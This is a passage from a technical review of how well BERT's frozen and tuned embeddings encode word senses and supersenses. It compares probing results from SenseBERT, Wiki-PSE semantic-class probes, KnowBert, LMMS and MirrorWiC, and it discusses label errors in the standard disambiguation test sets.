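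The true score is probably higher still, since some wrong noun and verb senses will have the right supersense. A lookup designed for supersenses could also add up a word's sense counts within each category. If a word occurs 40 times in one artifact sense and 30 times in each of two food senses, this lookup would choose food, with 60 occurrences, even though the word's most frequent sense is an artifact.

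Results for other coarse labels suggest how large these gains might be. The most-frequent-sense baseline scored 76.2 on Loureiro and colleagues' broad subject areas. Izquierdo, Suárez and Rigau's *Exploring the Automatic Selection of Basic Level Concepts* reports more than 75% accuracy for a similar rule on a different set of WordNet categories. A supersense lookup might therefore score in the seventies on SemEval-SS. If so, even fine-tuned BERT would have a fairly modest lead over it.

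### Why the comparison is unequal

The frequency-table lookup gets help that the classifier apparently did not have. The test data supply each word's dictionary form and part of speech, and Raganato and colleagues corrected the 3.9% of test words that their software had tagged wrongly. WordNet then limits the lookup to categories that the word can have. The comparison therefore doesn't show that BERT's embeddings contain less information about meaning than a frequency table.

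The test words that Lacerra and colleagues used had only 2.34 possible supersenses each on average, so picking one of a word's supersenses at random would be right at least 1/2.34, or 43%, of the time.

The lookup also stores a separate answer for each of the 22,436 different words with labelled examples in SemCor, whereas a linear classifier uses the same weights for all of them.

The comparison shows that a score of 65 or 67 is not evidence that the classifier used context. To find out what context contributed, researchers could apply the same candidate filter to the lookup and the classifier. They could also train the same linear classifier on BERT's stored input vectors and measure how much higher it scores with the output embeddings.

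A linear classifier can handle an open choice among 45 categories, since it scored 79.5 on the same test with frozen embeddings from SenseBERT-large. BERT's lower score must therefore depend at least partly on how its embeddings arrange the categories.

### A much higher score with the same labels

Lacerra and colleagues obtained a very different result with frozen BERT and supersenses. Their main aim was to introduce CSI, a new set of 45 labels based on subject areas such as law and transport. To compare it with supersenses and with an older set called WordNet Domains, they trained the same classifiers on each set of labels. They used SemCor for training and kept the weights of the language models frozen. The scores for supersenses were:

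| Frozen model | Classifier | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo | Two recurrent layers with attention | 80.3 |
| BERT-base | Two recurrent layers with attention | 79.8 |
| BERT-large | One fully connected layer | 81.8 |

The fully connected layer seems to be much the same kind of classifier as the one Levine and colleagues trained. Yet it scored 14.5 points higher with the same size of BERT, and slightly higher than their fine-tuned BERT-large.

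One possible reason is that the two groups tested different words. To compare the three sets of labels fairly, Lacerra and colleagues kept only words whose senses had a label in all three. This left about 153,000 of SemCor's 226,000 training examples, or 67.5%. They restricted the test words in the same way and used one of the five test sets, SemEval-2007, for development instead of testing.

The omitted words might have been unusually difficult, but they would need to be very difficult to explain the whole difference. Suppose that the restriction kept the same share of test words as of training examples, and that the classifier trained by Levine and colleagues would also have scored 81.8 on them. Its accuracy x on the omitted words must then satisfy

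0.675 × 81.8 + 0.325 × x = 67.3,

which gives x ≈ 37%. Accuracy that low seems unlikely, especially if the omitted words included many adjectives and adverbs.

The scoring rule probably had little effect on the supersense scores. Lacerra and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of the correct labels for a test word. This helps with CSI and WordNet Domains, where one sense can have several labels. A WordNet sense has only one supersense, so the rule could help only if annotators had accepted more than one sense of the word.

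A candidate filter could explain more of the gap. It would have to correct 44% of the errors to raise accuracy from 67.3% to 81.8%. That is plausible if many of the errors assigned a word to a category it can never have. Lacerra and colleagues don't state whether they used a filter or which of BERT's layers supplied the embeddings. Different training settings could also account for part of the gap.

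### Words without labelled examples

A second experiment by Lacerra and colleagues offers a clue about the filter, as well as a better test of whether supersenses generalise across words. They chose 100 words at random and removed every labelled example of them from the training data. They used 30 of the words for development and 70 for testing. After training the BERT-large classifier on everything else, they tested it on the 70 words, then gave it three or five examples of each and trained only its final layer further. They repeated this with three random samples of words and averaged the results:

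| Training examples of each test word | Supersense F1 | Average number of possible labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62.6 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 67.8 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 1.73 |

A lookup that gave each word its most frequent supersense in SemCor scored 68.7. The classifier did worse with no labeled examples per word and better with five, the most it was given. But the lookup used all of SemCor's labels for those words.

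The score of 62.6 is good evidence that BERT's vectors reflect supersenses to some extent, because the classifier could not have memorised the usual categories of words missing from its training data. However, the information about a word's category could come from the word itself as well as from its context.

The drop in the average number of possible labels, from 4.07 to 1.51, is harder to explain, because WordNet's list for a word doesn't get shorter when a classifier receives more training examples. The cause could be a candidate filter that let the classifier choose only labels it had seen for each word, and used WordNet's full list when it had seen none. The averages could also have changed if the three conditions used different test items.

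Frozen BERT also did well in a test by Proietti and colleagues. They trained their small non-linear network on the concatenated vectors from BERT-large's last four layers, and it chose the correct fine sense for 81.8% of 17,206 test words. As with the lookup, it must therefore have identified at least 81.8% of their supersenses. The test was easier in some ways, because about 18% of the words had only one listed sense. Proietti and colleagues had also mixed SemCor, WordNet's example sentences and the standard test sets before splitting them into training and test data, which were therefore probably more alike than in SemEval-SS. Still, the result suggests that frozen BERT-large contains considerably more information about supersenses than a score of 67.3 indicates.

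### Semantic classes from Wikipedia

*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) used labels from Wiki-PSE instead of WordNet. Wiki-PSE is a version of English Wikipedia with words labelled in context using 34 semantic classes, including organisations, foods, languages, diseases, currencies and TV channels. For example, "Apple" is an organisation in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy".

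The dataset has 35,399 training words with about 2.2 million contexts, and 44,250 test words with about 2.7 million. No word appears in both sets. Zhao and colleagues took at most 100 contexts for each word-class pair, which stopped very common names such as "France" from dominating the data.

For each class, the researchers trained a separate network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units to decide whether an embedding belonged to that class. Together, the 34 networks have about 26.8 million parameters, nearly 800 times as many as a linear supersense classifier for BERT-base. The researchers kept BERT-base frozen, and when it split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors.

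The scoring rule combines all of a word's contexts in a given class into a single decision. For example, "Airheads" can be a sweet or a film. The film sense occurs in 47 contexts, and the classifier gets full credit if it recognises it in at least 24 of them. The F1 score counts these combined decisions across all classes and words.

Zhao and colleagues report that BERT reached almost 85% by this measure. In one experiment on their development data, the final layer scored 83.5%. They consider this high but see room for improvement.

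### How much did context contribute?

Zhao and colleagues also tested vectors that ignore the sentence, and vectors that represent it only as an unordered collection of words:

| Vector | Changes with the sentence | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random vector for each word | No | 26.7% |
| BERT's input vectors | No | 65.2% |
| GloVe, a set of static embeddings | No | 68.0% |
| Average of a word's BERT embeddings, best layer | No | 80.8% |
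| Average of random vectors for the words in the sentence | Yes | 63.0% |
| Average of static fastText embeddings for the words in the sentence | Yes | 70.7% |
| BERT's final layer | Yes | 83.5% |

The final-layer score is for the development data and the others are for the test data, but the two sets gave similar results where Zhao and colleagues report both.

Averaging all of a word's BERT embeddings into a single vector still scored 80.8%, far above ordinary static embeddings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that BERT may perform well mainly because it learns good representations of words, and less because it adapts them to each sentence.

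However, the difference between 80.8% and 83.5% probably understates the value of context. With one vector per word, the classifier only has to predict which classes "Apple" can ever belong to, whereas with contextual embeddings it has to predict the word's class in a particular passage. The single vector also contains information from many sentences, because it is an average of embeddings that BERT computed using context.

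The score for averaged random vectors shows how much a classifier can learn from a sentence's vocabulary. These vectors have no built-in meaning, but each word has the same vector wherever it occurs, so the classifier can learn which words tend to accompany each class. This fits the earlier evidence that co-occurrence provides much of what a model needs to tell meanings apart. Even so, BERT's final layer scored 16 points higher than an average of the sentence's BERT input vectors, which suggests that self-attention adds a great deal beyond averaging the words.

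### Layers and nearby words

Performance improved with each layer of BERT, but the gains became smaller. The second layer added about four points over the first, whereas the last two layers added very little. Zhao and colleagues, citing Voita and colleagues, attribute this plateau to the top layers specialising in predicting masked words. If the top layers do recover the word's identity, this apparently did not make the semantic classes harder to identify, at least for a non-linear classifier.

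To measure how much of a sentence BERT needed, the researchers kept only 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 words on each side of the target. The first few words helped most, and wider windows brought only small further gains. The researchers concluded that BERT makes effective use of about five words on each side.

One example is the sentence "The Azande speak Zande, which they call Pa-Zande", where "Zande" means the language, though it can also mean the people. The classifier missed the language class without context but answered correctly when given two words on each side, because it could then use "speak".

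When BERT received only the target word, all its layers did about equally badly. The upper layers' advantage over the lower ones therefore comes from information from other words, rather than from further processing of the word itself. This advantage was also more noticeable with wider windows.

Zhao and colleagues describe two situations in which context failed to help. In one, BERT's tokeniser split important words into pieces. For example, a passage about brain development mentioned neurotransmitters, which should have helped to identify "glutamate" as a biology term. But the tokeniser split "neurotransmitters" into six pieces and "glutamate" into four, and the researchers suspect that noise from these short pieces obscured the useful evidence.

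In the other, the passage gave too little information. Their example is "Chase also said he wanted Imperioli because he had been in Goodfellas", where the correct class for "Goodfellas" is art. A reader who had never heard of the film might guess that "Goodfellas" was a band or a company. The classifier depends on BERT having learned about the film during pre-training, so this failure may reflect missing world knowledge as much as poor use of context. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often either problem occurred.

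### Explaining the gap between 65 and 85

These studies reached very different scores with frozen BERT, but their tests differed in many ways at once:

| | Levine and colleagues | Lacerra and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 65.1 with BERT-base, 67.3 with BERT-large | 81.8 with BERT-large | Almost 85 with BERT-base |
| Labels | 45 supersenses | 45 supersenses | 34 classes |
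| Words | Four parts of speech | Four parts of speech, restricted set | Mostly names and other nouns |
| Classifier | Linear | One fully connected layer | 34 non-linear networks |
| Training examples | 226,036 | About 153,000 | About 2.2 million |
| Scoring | Each occurrence | Each occurrence | Majority of a word's contexts in a class |

Changing the labels can move the score by several points. With the same BERT-large classifier and training words, Lacerra and colleagues scored 81.8 on supersenses, 83.8 on CSI and 87.2 on WordNet Domains. The WordNet Domains score is less impressive because more than 18% of WordNet's synsets fall into a catch-all category. The experiment did not include the Wikipedia classes.

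Those classes may be easier because so many of the examples are names. People, places and organisations account for 62% of the combinations of word and class in the test set. Distinguishing a person from a place often takes only a few nearby words, whereas WordNet's labels require more abstract distinctions, such as between an act and an event. None of these studies tested the same words with both sets of labels.

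Verbs had the lowest scores on fine senses, so they are another plausible source of difficulty, but they can't explain the whole gap. They make up 23% of the words in SemEval-SS. If frozen BERT-base labelled only half of them correctly, its accuracy on the remaining words would be about 70%, far below 85%.

Majority scoring could have a larger effect. If a classifier had a 60% chance of recognising the film sense of "Airheads" in each of its 47 contexts, and its errors were independent, it would recognise at least 24 of them, and get full credit, about 92% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because a classifier that misclassifies a word in one context will often do so in others, so the benefit is probably smaller. Zhao and colleagues do not give a score for individual contexts, which would show how large the benefit is.

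There is partial evidence that more training data raises the score. When Lacerra and colleagues trained on all the SemCor words that had CSI labels, instead of only those with labels in all three sets, the number of training examples grew from about 153,000 to 198,000 and their CSI score rose from 83.8 to 85.9. Zhao and colleagues had roughly ten times as many examples, but they tested only on words missing from the training set. This should have made their task harder, so it can't help explain their higher score.

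Zhao and colleagues did not train a linear classifier for comparison, so it is also unclear how much the non-linear networks helped. Lacerra and colleagues' score of 81.8 suggests that good results do not require a hidden layer, although their classifier may have benefited from a candidate filter.

Zhao and colleagues also showed that a probe depends strongly on how a model arranges information. They fine-tuned BERT to identify parts of speech and then applied their original probes to its new embeddings. The final-layer score fell from 83.5% to 7.2%. New probes trained on the same embeddings scored 73.5%, so most of the information about semantic classes was still there.

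## Adding sense information to pre-training, or drawing it out afterwards

Fine-tuning on parts of speech made semantic classes harder to read from BERT's embeddings, so other training might make them easier to read. Levine and colleagues tried this with SenseBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained to predict supersenses as well as words. Other researchers kept BERT's pre-training unchanged and looked for better ways to recover senses afterwards.

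### How SenseBERT learns supersenses

BERT's training text has billions of words, too many to label by hand, so Levine and colleagues took rough labels from WordNet. For each word w in the vocabulary, a program looks up the word's dictionary form and collects the supersenses of all its synsets in a set A(w). The set for "sword" contains only noun.artifact, while the set for "bass" includes the six noun categories that cover its meanings, from the fish to the singer. Some very common words get an empty set because their WordNet entries are misleading. For example, WordNet lists "he" as helium but not as a pronoun. Words of up to three letters also get an empty set because they are often abbreviations, but this excludes "dog" and "car" too.

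SenseBERT has a second readout with one row for each of the 45 supersenses. At a hidden word, it turns the final vector into a probability p(s | c) for each supersense s in context c. The first new loss rewards the model for choosing any supersense that the hidden word can have:

L_allowed = −log Σ p(s | c), summing over s in A(w).

For "sword", this is ordinary cross-entropy with the label noun.artifact. For "bass", the loss is zero whether the model puts all its probability on food, on animals or on any mixture of the six categories. Levine and colleagues worried that the model would settle on one of them too early in training, so they added a regulariser that favours spreading the probability evenly:

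L_reg = −(1/|A(w)|) Σ log p(s | c), summing over s in A(w),

where |A(w)| is the number of supersenses in the set. If the model gives food 95% and the other five categories for "bass" 1% each, L_reg is 3.85. If it gives all six the same probability, L_reg falls to 1.79. SenseBERT minimises the sum of both new losses and BERT's original ones.

SenseBERT also uses the supersense rows in its input, adding the row of every supersense in A(w) to the word's stored vector. The input vector for an unmasked "bass" therefore includes the rows for all its possible categories before the model has processed any context. Levine and colleagues expected this to help most with rare words, whose stored vectors receive little training.

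SenseBERT's training also hides words with a single supersense more often than others, because their labels are unambiguous. It hides half of these words in each passage, up to a limit of 40% of all hidden words. Its vocabulary grew from 30,000 to 60,000 entries, so that more words stay whole and SenseBERT can learn their supersenses. The larger vocabulary added about 23 million parameters to the base model's 110 million.

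### Averaging out noisy labels

The two supersense losses never specify which meaning of an individual word is correct. That information comes from different words that fit the same context, such as "bass", "chocolate" and "pickle" in "This ___ is delicious". All three can be foods, although "chocolate" can also be a colour (noun.attribute) and "pickle" a difficult situation (noun.state).

Suppose that the three words are equally common in this context and that "chocolate" and "pickle" have only the two supersenses mentioned. The probabilities that minimise the combined supersense loss are then:

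| Supersense | If only "bass" fits | If all three words fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| noun.food | 17% | 56% |
| noun.attribute | 17% | 19% |
| noun.state | 0% | 11% |
| Each of the other four categories for "bass" | 17% | 3% |

Without the regulariser, the model could reduce the loss to zero by giving the food category a probability of 100%. The regulariser keeps some probability on the wrong categories, but food remains by far the most probable.

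This averaging should work less well when many words share the same ambiguity. WordNet lists "trout", like many other fish, as both an animal and a food. If nearly every word that fits "They caught ___ in the lake" has both labels, the losses barely favor the animal label over the food label. The model would have to learn the difference from contexts that also fit words with only one of these labels. This may be why Levine and colleagues hide single-label words more often.

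Levine and colleagues say that SenseBERT needed no human annotation. This is true of the training sentences, but for a large part of its vocabulary the model is also given the categories each word can have, which lexicographers had already decided.

### SenseBERT's scores

SenseBERT did much better than BERT in the frozen test and somewhat better after fine-tuning:

| Model | SemEval-SS, frozen | Gain over BERT | SemEval-SS, fine-tuned | Gain over BERT | WiC |
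| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SenseBERT-base | 75.6 | 10.5 | 83.0 | 3.8 | 70.3 |
| SenseBERT-large | 79.5 | 12.2 | 83.7 | 2.6 | 72.1 |

With frozen embeddings, the large model made 37% fewer errors than BERT-large. The advantage shrank after fine-tuning, so SemCor's labels can make up for most of what BERT missed by pre-training without supersenses.

On WiC, the Word-in-Context task, BERT-large scored 69.6 and SenseBERT-large scored 72.1. The difference amounts to 35 of the 1,400 test pairs, and each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The way researchers use a model can change its score by more than 2.5 points. *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) lists two published WiC scores for BERT-large, 65.5 and 69.5. WiC is also not fully independent of SenseBERT's training, because the two uses in every pair labelled "different"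 belong to different supersenses.

Levine and colleagues tested SenseBERT on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, to check that it had not lost other abilities. SenseBERT-base scored 77.9 and BERT-base 77.5. All of this difference comes from a 4.5-point gain on judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, and several other scores fell slightly.

### Was masked-word prediction at fault?

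The frozen scores are consistent with BERT's embeddings lacking supersense information because masked-word prediction did not require it. However, SenseBERT differs from BERT in several other ways that could also have raised its score.

SenseBERT's input vectors may matter most. A linear probe on BERT has to learn from labelled examples that "trout" is never an artifact, whereas SenseBERT receives this information in its input. If the information survives to the last layer, a probe can use it much like a candidate filter. So SenseBERT-base's 75.6 is weak evidence that its embeddings reflect context, since a lookup table that ignores the sentence might also score in the seventies.

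An experiment on BERT suggests how much a candidate filter can contribute. In *Moving Down the Long Tail of Word Sense Disambiguation*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2020) trained a linear classifier on SemCor, with the final layer of frozen BERT-base as input. The classifier chose only among the fine-grained senses that WordNet lists for each word, and it used WordNet's first sense for words missing from SemCor. It scored 73.7 on the same 7,253 words that SemEval-SS uses.

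As with the lookup table, the accuracy on fine senses sets a minimum for supersenses. The classifier must have found the right supersense for at least

0.757 × 4,300 + 0.637 × 1,652 + 0.780 × 955 + 346 ≈ 5,398 words,

or 74.4%. This is nine points above the frozen BERT-base score that Levine and colleagues reported, and only about one point below SenseBERT-base. If the classifier also found the right supersense for every adjective, it would reach 77.3%. A candidate filter and a fallback for unseen words can thus raise BERT's score by about as much as SenseBERT's changes did. SenseBERT would probably benefit from a filter too, so this does not show that the new losses were useless. It does show that BERT's low score depended heavily on the open choice among 45 categories.

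The test also suits SenseBERT unusually well, because the model's second readout and the probe in the frozen test are both linear classifiers with 45 rows, applied to the last layer. Pre-training therefore directly trained SenseBERT to make WordNet's categories linearly readable in that layer. Its good results are unsurprising, and they don't show that it would do better with categories from another source.

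For BERT, by contrast, it is better to probe a layer below the last. In *LMMS Reloaded*, Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2021) tested every layer of 14 models from the BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, and the last layer was never the best for word senses. In five of the six versions of BERT, the second-to-last layer was best at choosing among a word's own senses. The gain was small. On the standard test collection, moving down one layer raised BERT-base's score from 72.1 to 72.9 and BERT-large's from 73.3 to 73.9. When the models had to choose among all the senses in WordNet, even lower layers did best, probably because they retain more information about the word itself. Lower layers might also work better for choosing among all supersenses.

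SenseBERT's training text also differed from that of Google's BERT, because Levine and colleagues could not obtain the book collection Google had used. For GLUE, they therefore trained their own BERT-base on SenseBERT's data, but for SemEval-SS they used Google's published models.

Several comparisons could separate these causes:

| Comparison | Cause it would test |
| --- | --- |
| Probe the BERT-base trained on SenseBERT's data | Training text |
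| Train BERT with the 60,000-word vocabulary | Vocabulary |
| Keep SenseBERT's new losses but remove supersenses from its input | Supersense losses |
| Add supersenses to BERT's input without the new losses | Supersenses in the input |
| Apply the same candidate filter to both models | Ruling out impossible categories |
| Probe both models for the Wikipedia classes | Match between training and test labels |

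Levine and colleagues report testing only the effect of vocabulary, and only after fine-tuning. BERT-base scored 79.2, while SenseBERT-base scored 81.9 with BERT's original vocabulary and 83.0 with a larger one. A third version of SenseBERT-base kept the original vocabulary but learned the supersenses of split words from the average of their pieces, and it scored 82.7. Most of the fine-tuned gain therefore did not depend on new vocabulary entries. The gain with the model frozen was much larger, but it remains unexplained because the paper does not break it down in the same way.

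Some of the missing tests would take little work. AI21 Labs released both sizes of SenseBERT with the supersense readout included, so researchers could score that readout on SemEval-SS without training a probe. They could also train a probe on the input vectors alone to measure how well the listed categories predict the supersense without context.

### Giving each word several output vectors

BERT's readout has only one row for all the meanings of "bass", which is another possible cause of its difficulties. Ansell, Bravo-Marquez and Pfahringer (2021), in *PolyLM*, changed this while keeping masked-word prediction and using no sense labels. Their model, PolyLM, has eight output vectors for each of about 10,000 words, mostly common ones, and one for every other word. The probability of a word is the sum over its vectors:

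p(w | c) = Σ p(s | c), summing over the vectors s that belong to w.

Giving a word several vectors does not by itself separate its senses. Suppose that "bass" is the hidden word in a fishing sentence and has one vector for the fish and one for the guitar. Let q be a vector's share of the probability of "bass", and p its probability among the vectors of all words. The word-prediction loss pushes each "bass" vector's score up in proportion to q − p, which is always positive, so even the guitar vector moves towards the fishing context.

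Ansell and colleagues added a "distinctness" loss that replaces q with a sharpened version, in which large shares grow and small ones shrink. If the model gives "bass" a probability of 50%, with 90% of that on the fish vector, the pushes are:

| Vector | q | p | Push from word prediction alone | Push with the distinctness loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fish | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
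| Guitar | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

With the distinctness loss, the guitar vector moves slightly away from the fishing sentence.

Ansell and colleagues tested PolyLM on word sense induction, which means grouping a word's uses without a list of senses. PolyLM scored 51.6 and 38.6 on two datasets. Removing the distinctness loss from a smaller version lowered its scores from 48.4 to 42.3 and from 34.5 to 30.5. Predicting words can therefore produce sense-like vectors without labels, at least when training also includes a loss that keeps those vectors apart.

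But BERT seems able to distinguish senses despite its single output row. The best earlier method, which scored 53.6 and 37.0 on the same datasets, uses BERT-large to predict words that could replace the ambiguous one, then clusters the predictions. This works because BERT predicts different replacements for each sense, such as "trout" for the fish and "guitar" for the instrument. PolyLM achieved similar results with 54 million parameters instead of 340 million, so the main benefit of separate vectors may be efficiency.

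### Giving BERT access to WordNet

KnowBert, a model by Peters and colleagues, adds WordNet to BERT-base between layers 10 and 11. It looks up the synsets that each word could belong to and compares the word's vector with a vector for each synset. It then averages the synset vectors, giving more weight to closer matches, and adds the result to the word's representation. Attention can then carry this information to the other words in the sentence. The synset vectors combine WordNet's links with its definitions.

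KnowBert, which learned partly from SemCor's labels to choose synsets, scored 74.9 on fine senses. A version that also had access to Wikipedia scored 75.1. The original BERT-base scored 73.1 with a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on SemCor. The gain is about two points, much smaller than SenseBERT's gain with frozen weights. One likely reason is that both systems chose only from the senses listed for each word, so KnowBert could not score higher by having learned which senses are possible.

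Access to WordNet also helped the model predict hidden words. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, was 5.5 for BERT-base and 4.1 with WordNet. To make the comparison fair, Peters and colleagues had trained BERT further on the same text. They also hid the synsets of hidden words so the synsets couldn't reveal the answers.

If part of this improvement comes from better information about the senses of visible words, then such information helps predict masked words, and BERT had not learned all it could use. However, the synset vectors also contain general knowledge from definitions. Access to Wikipedia alone reduced perplexity to 4.3, so the improvement may have little to do with choosing the right sense.

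### Averaging BERT's vectors for each sense

Other methods keep BERT's ordinary pre-training and change only how they use its vectors to identify senses. *Language Modelling Makes Sense* (Loureiro and Jorge, 2019) starts from nearest-average classification, using the average BERT-large vector for each sense labelled in SemCor.

SemCor covers only 16% of WordNet's 206,949 senses, so Loureiro and Jorge estimated the missing averages from related senses. They first used synonyms in the same synset, then senses with the same broader concept, and finally all senses in the same supersense:

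| Source of sense vectors | Share of WordNet covered | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SemCor only | 16% | 68.9 |
| Plus synonyms | 27% | 70.0 |
| Plus senses with the same broader concept | 75% | 73.0 |
| Plus senses in the same supersense | 100% | 73.8 |

The rise of nearly five points suggests that BERT places related senses close enough together for one to substitute for another. Most of the gain came from shared broader concepts. Supersenses added only 0.8 points, though they were needed for senses that nothing more specific covered.

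Loureiro and Jorge then ran each WordNet definition through BERT and attached the definition's average vector to the sense. This raised the score to 75.4, compared with 73.5 for a simpler method that used BERT's vectors and fell back on the most frequent sense for words missing from SemCor. Definitions alone, with no labelled sentences, scored 58.7, below the most-frequent-sense baseline of 64.8, which does use SemCor's labels. Since BERT's weights stayed fixed, the contextual information these methods used was already in its embeddings.

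When Loureiro and Jorge allowed every sense in WordNet as an answer, the method's score without definitions fell from 73.8 to 42.7. Adding a static embedding that helps to identify the word raised the score to 64.4. Many of the wrong answers must therefore have been senses of other words, which a candidate filter would rule out.

The open method had particular trouble with verbs. Even with definitions and static embeddings, it matched 20% of verbs to adjective senses and 9% to noun senses. Matching a verb to an adjective sense also gives it the wrong supersense. The method chose the nearest neighbour among more than 200,000 senses, so these rates may not apply to a trained supersense probe, but similar confusion could have lowered frozen BERT's score on SemEval-SS.

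### When does fine-tuning help?

Fine-tuning raised BERT's supersense scores by about 14 points, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer found no improvement from fine-tuning their fine-sense classifier with either size of BERT or RoBERTa. Their classifier had a candidate filter, while the one that Levine and colleagues trained apparently did not. Much of BERT's gain from fine-tuning on SemEval-SS may therefore have come from learning which categories each word can have. The fine-sense task also had many more labels, which left far fewer training examples for each. SemCor has an average of about 5,000 examples for each supersense but only about seven for each of the fine senses it covers.

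Other evidence suggests a modest effect. Loureiro and colleagues considered nearest-neighbour classification with frozen embeddings a more solid choice for word sense disambiguation than fine-tuning. *LMMS Reloaded* describes fine-tuning's advantage as narrow under comparable conditions.

Fine-tuning can teach BERT new distinctions as well as rearrange those it learned in pre-training. Testing the model on words and senses missing from the fine-tuning data can help to tell these effects apart, because it can't rely on memorised labels for them.

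### Training BERT to match words with definitions

Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran such a test with a system that uses two copies of BERT-base. One produces a vector for the ambiguous word from its sentence, and the other produces a vector for each sense from its dictionary definition. A sense's score is the dot product of the two vectors. Training on SemCor adjusts both copies so that the correct sense scores higher than the word's other listed senses.

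| Test words | Frozen BERT-base, linear classifier | Trained with definitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 73.7 | 79.0 |
| Most frequent sense of the word | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Less frequent senses | 37.0 | 52.6 |
| Senses missing from SemCor | 53.6 | 68.9 |
| Words missing from SemCor | 84.9 | 91.2 |

Nearly all the improvement came from less common senses. The frozen classifier had probably learned to favour frequent senses, a bias that reflects the classifier and its training data as much as BERT. In SemCor, for instance, 90% of the uses of "plant" have one of its two most common senses, and five of its ten senses never appear.

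The gain on senses missing from SemCor could come from what BERT learned in pre-training, from a general skill of matching words to definitions learned from SemCor, or from the definitions themselves, but not from memorising those senses' labels. The frozen classifier was not given definitions and could not choose a sense it had not seen, except by falling back on WordNet's first sense for unseen words. The comparison therefore overstates how much the training improved BERT's vectors.

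Blevins and Zettlemoyer also froze one copy of BERT at a time and measured the effect on their development set:

| System | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Frozen BERT-base with a linear classifier | 68.6 |
| Both copies trained | 74.5 |
| Copy that reads sentences frozen | 70.1 |
| Copy that reads definitions frozen | 68.1 |

With the sentence copy frozen, the words kept their original BERT vectors and training could change only the definitions' vectors. This system still scored 1.5 points higher than the linear classifier, so better use of unchanged vectors may explain that much of the total 5.9-point gain. The other 4.4 points appeared only when training could also change the words' vectors. However, the development set has just 455 test words, so 1.5 points is about seven words and could easily be chance. Freezing both copies would show how well BERT matches words to definitions before any further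 training, but the paper gives no score for this.

### Tuning BERT without sense labels

The clearest test of whether BERT already has sense information is to improve its embeddings without adding any such information. *MirrorWiC* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) did this with 10,000 unlabelled Wikipedia sentences, a tiny amount compared with the 3.3 billion words BERT was pre-trained on.

Their method picks a random word in each sentence and makes two copies of the sentence. In one copy, it hides some of the text on both sides of the chosen word. It also switches off a random 40% of the values in the network's layers, a technique called dropout, so that the two copies produce different vectors for the same word. Training then pulls these two vectors together and pushes them away from the vectors for other sentences. For one sentence, the loss is

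L = −log [exp(cos(f, f′)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(f, f_j)/τ)],

where f and f′ are the word's vectors in the two copies, the f_j are the vectors from other sentences, cos is cosine similarity and τ is a constant set to 0.04. The loss pushes two uses of "bass" in different sentences apart even if both refer to the fish, so it contains no information about which uses share a sense.

The tuned models did better on several tests:

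| Test | Original BERT | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WiC, test set | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| Fine senses, one example or definition per sense | 52.9% | 57.1% |

BERT scored 69.0% on WiC after fine-tuning on the task's labelled pairs, so tuning without sense labels worked about as well. RoBERTa and DeBERTa also improved by about five points each on fine-grained senses. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method mostly draws out knowledge the model already has. In support of this, WiC accuracy stopped improving after 10,000 sentences, and accuracy on another word-similarity test declined. If the model had been learning new facts about words, more text should have kept helping.

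The experiment did use some labels indirectly, because Liu and colleagues chose the dropout rate and other settings using WiC's 638 labelled development pairs. The results were sensitive to this choice. On those pairs, BERT scored 68.5% before tuning. After tuning, it scored 71.9% with 40% dropout, 68.8% with 50% and 68.0% with none. But 638 yes-or-no answers can't teach a model the senses of thousands of words, and the same settings improved results on fine-grained senses.

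Part of the WiC improvement came from labelling more pairs as having the same meaning. Of the 94 development answers that changed, 72 changed from "different" to "same", and 43 of those 72 changes were correct. One correct change was for "spend" in "Spend money" and in a sentence about spending on gambling. Another change, for "hell" in "War is hell" and "The hell of battle", was scored as incorrect, though many readers would also say the word has the same meaning in both.

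Liu and colleagues link the improvement to how the vectors are spread out. BERT's embeddings point in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated words have fairly similar vectors. Tuning spread them out, especially in the last four layers, which made cosine similarity a better measure of similarity in meaning.

This may matter less for a linear probe than for the similarity comparisons in these tests. If all vectors share a large common component, a probe can cancel it by adjusting the constant for each category, but cosine similarity cannot. Liu and colleagues did not train a supersense probe on their tuned embeddings. A substantial rise in the open-choice score on SemEval-SS after the same tuning would be strong evidence that BERT already had the missing supersense information in a form a linear probe could not read.

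## How sense labels limit what a probe can show

A probe with perfect embeddings would still fall short of 100% on SemEval-SS, because its score counts matches with human labels and some of those labels are wrong. Suppose that a probe chooses the right supersense for a share a of the test words, that a share e of the test labels are wrong, and that the probe and the annotators make unrelated mistakes. The score is then roughly

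a(1 − e),

so a probe that is right 90% of the time would score about 83% on a test with 8% wrong labels.

Scattered labelling mistakes in the training data do little harm to a linear probe, because it has thousands of examples for most supersenses and the mistakes partly cancel out. Consistent mistakes do more harm because the probe learns them. If SemCor's annotators had labelled most cooked bass as animals, for example, the probe would do the same, and it would lose a point whenever a test annotator correctly chose food. If the test annotators had the same habit, the probe's wrong answers would count as correct.

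### Errors in the standard test sets

Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022), in *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, asked a linguist with long experience of WordNet to recheck 5,523 words in the standard test collection. They left out words with a single sense, as well as the test set that researchers often use for development. They were especially interested in a "hard core" of words that seven leading systems had all got wrong, 500 of which were among those rechecked:

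| Linguist's verdict | All rechecked words | Hard core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label correct | 72.6% | 44.6% |
| Label correct, but other senses also fit | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Wrong sense | 8.0% | 17.8% |
| No suitable sense in WordNet | 6.8% | 14.2% |
| Word wrongly divided or given the wrong dictionary form | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Wrong part of speech | 0.3% | 0.0% |

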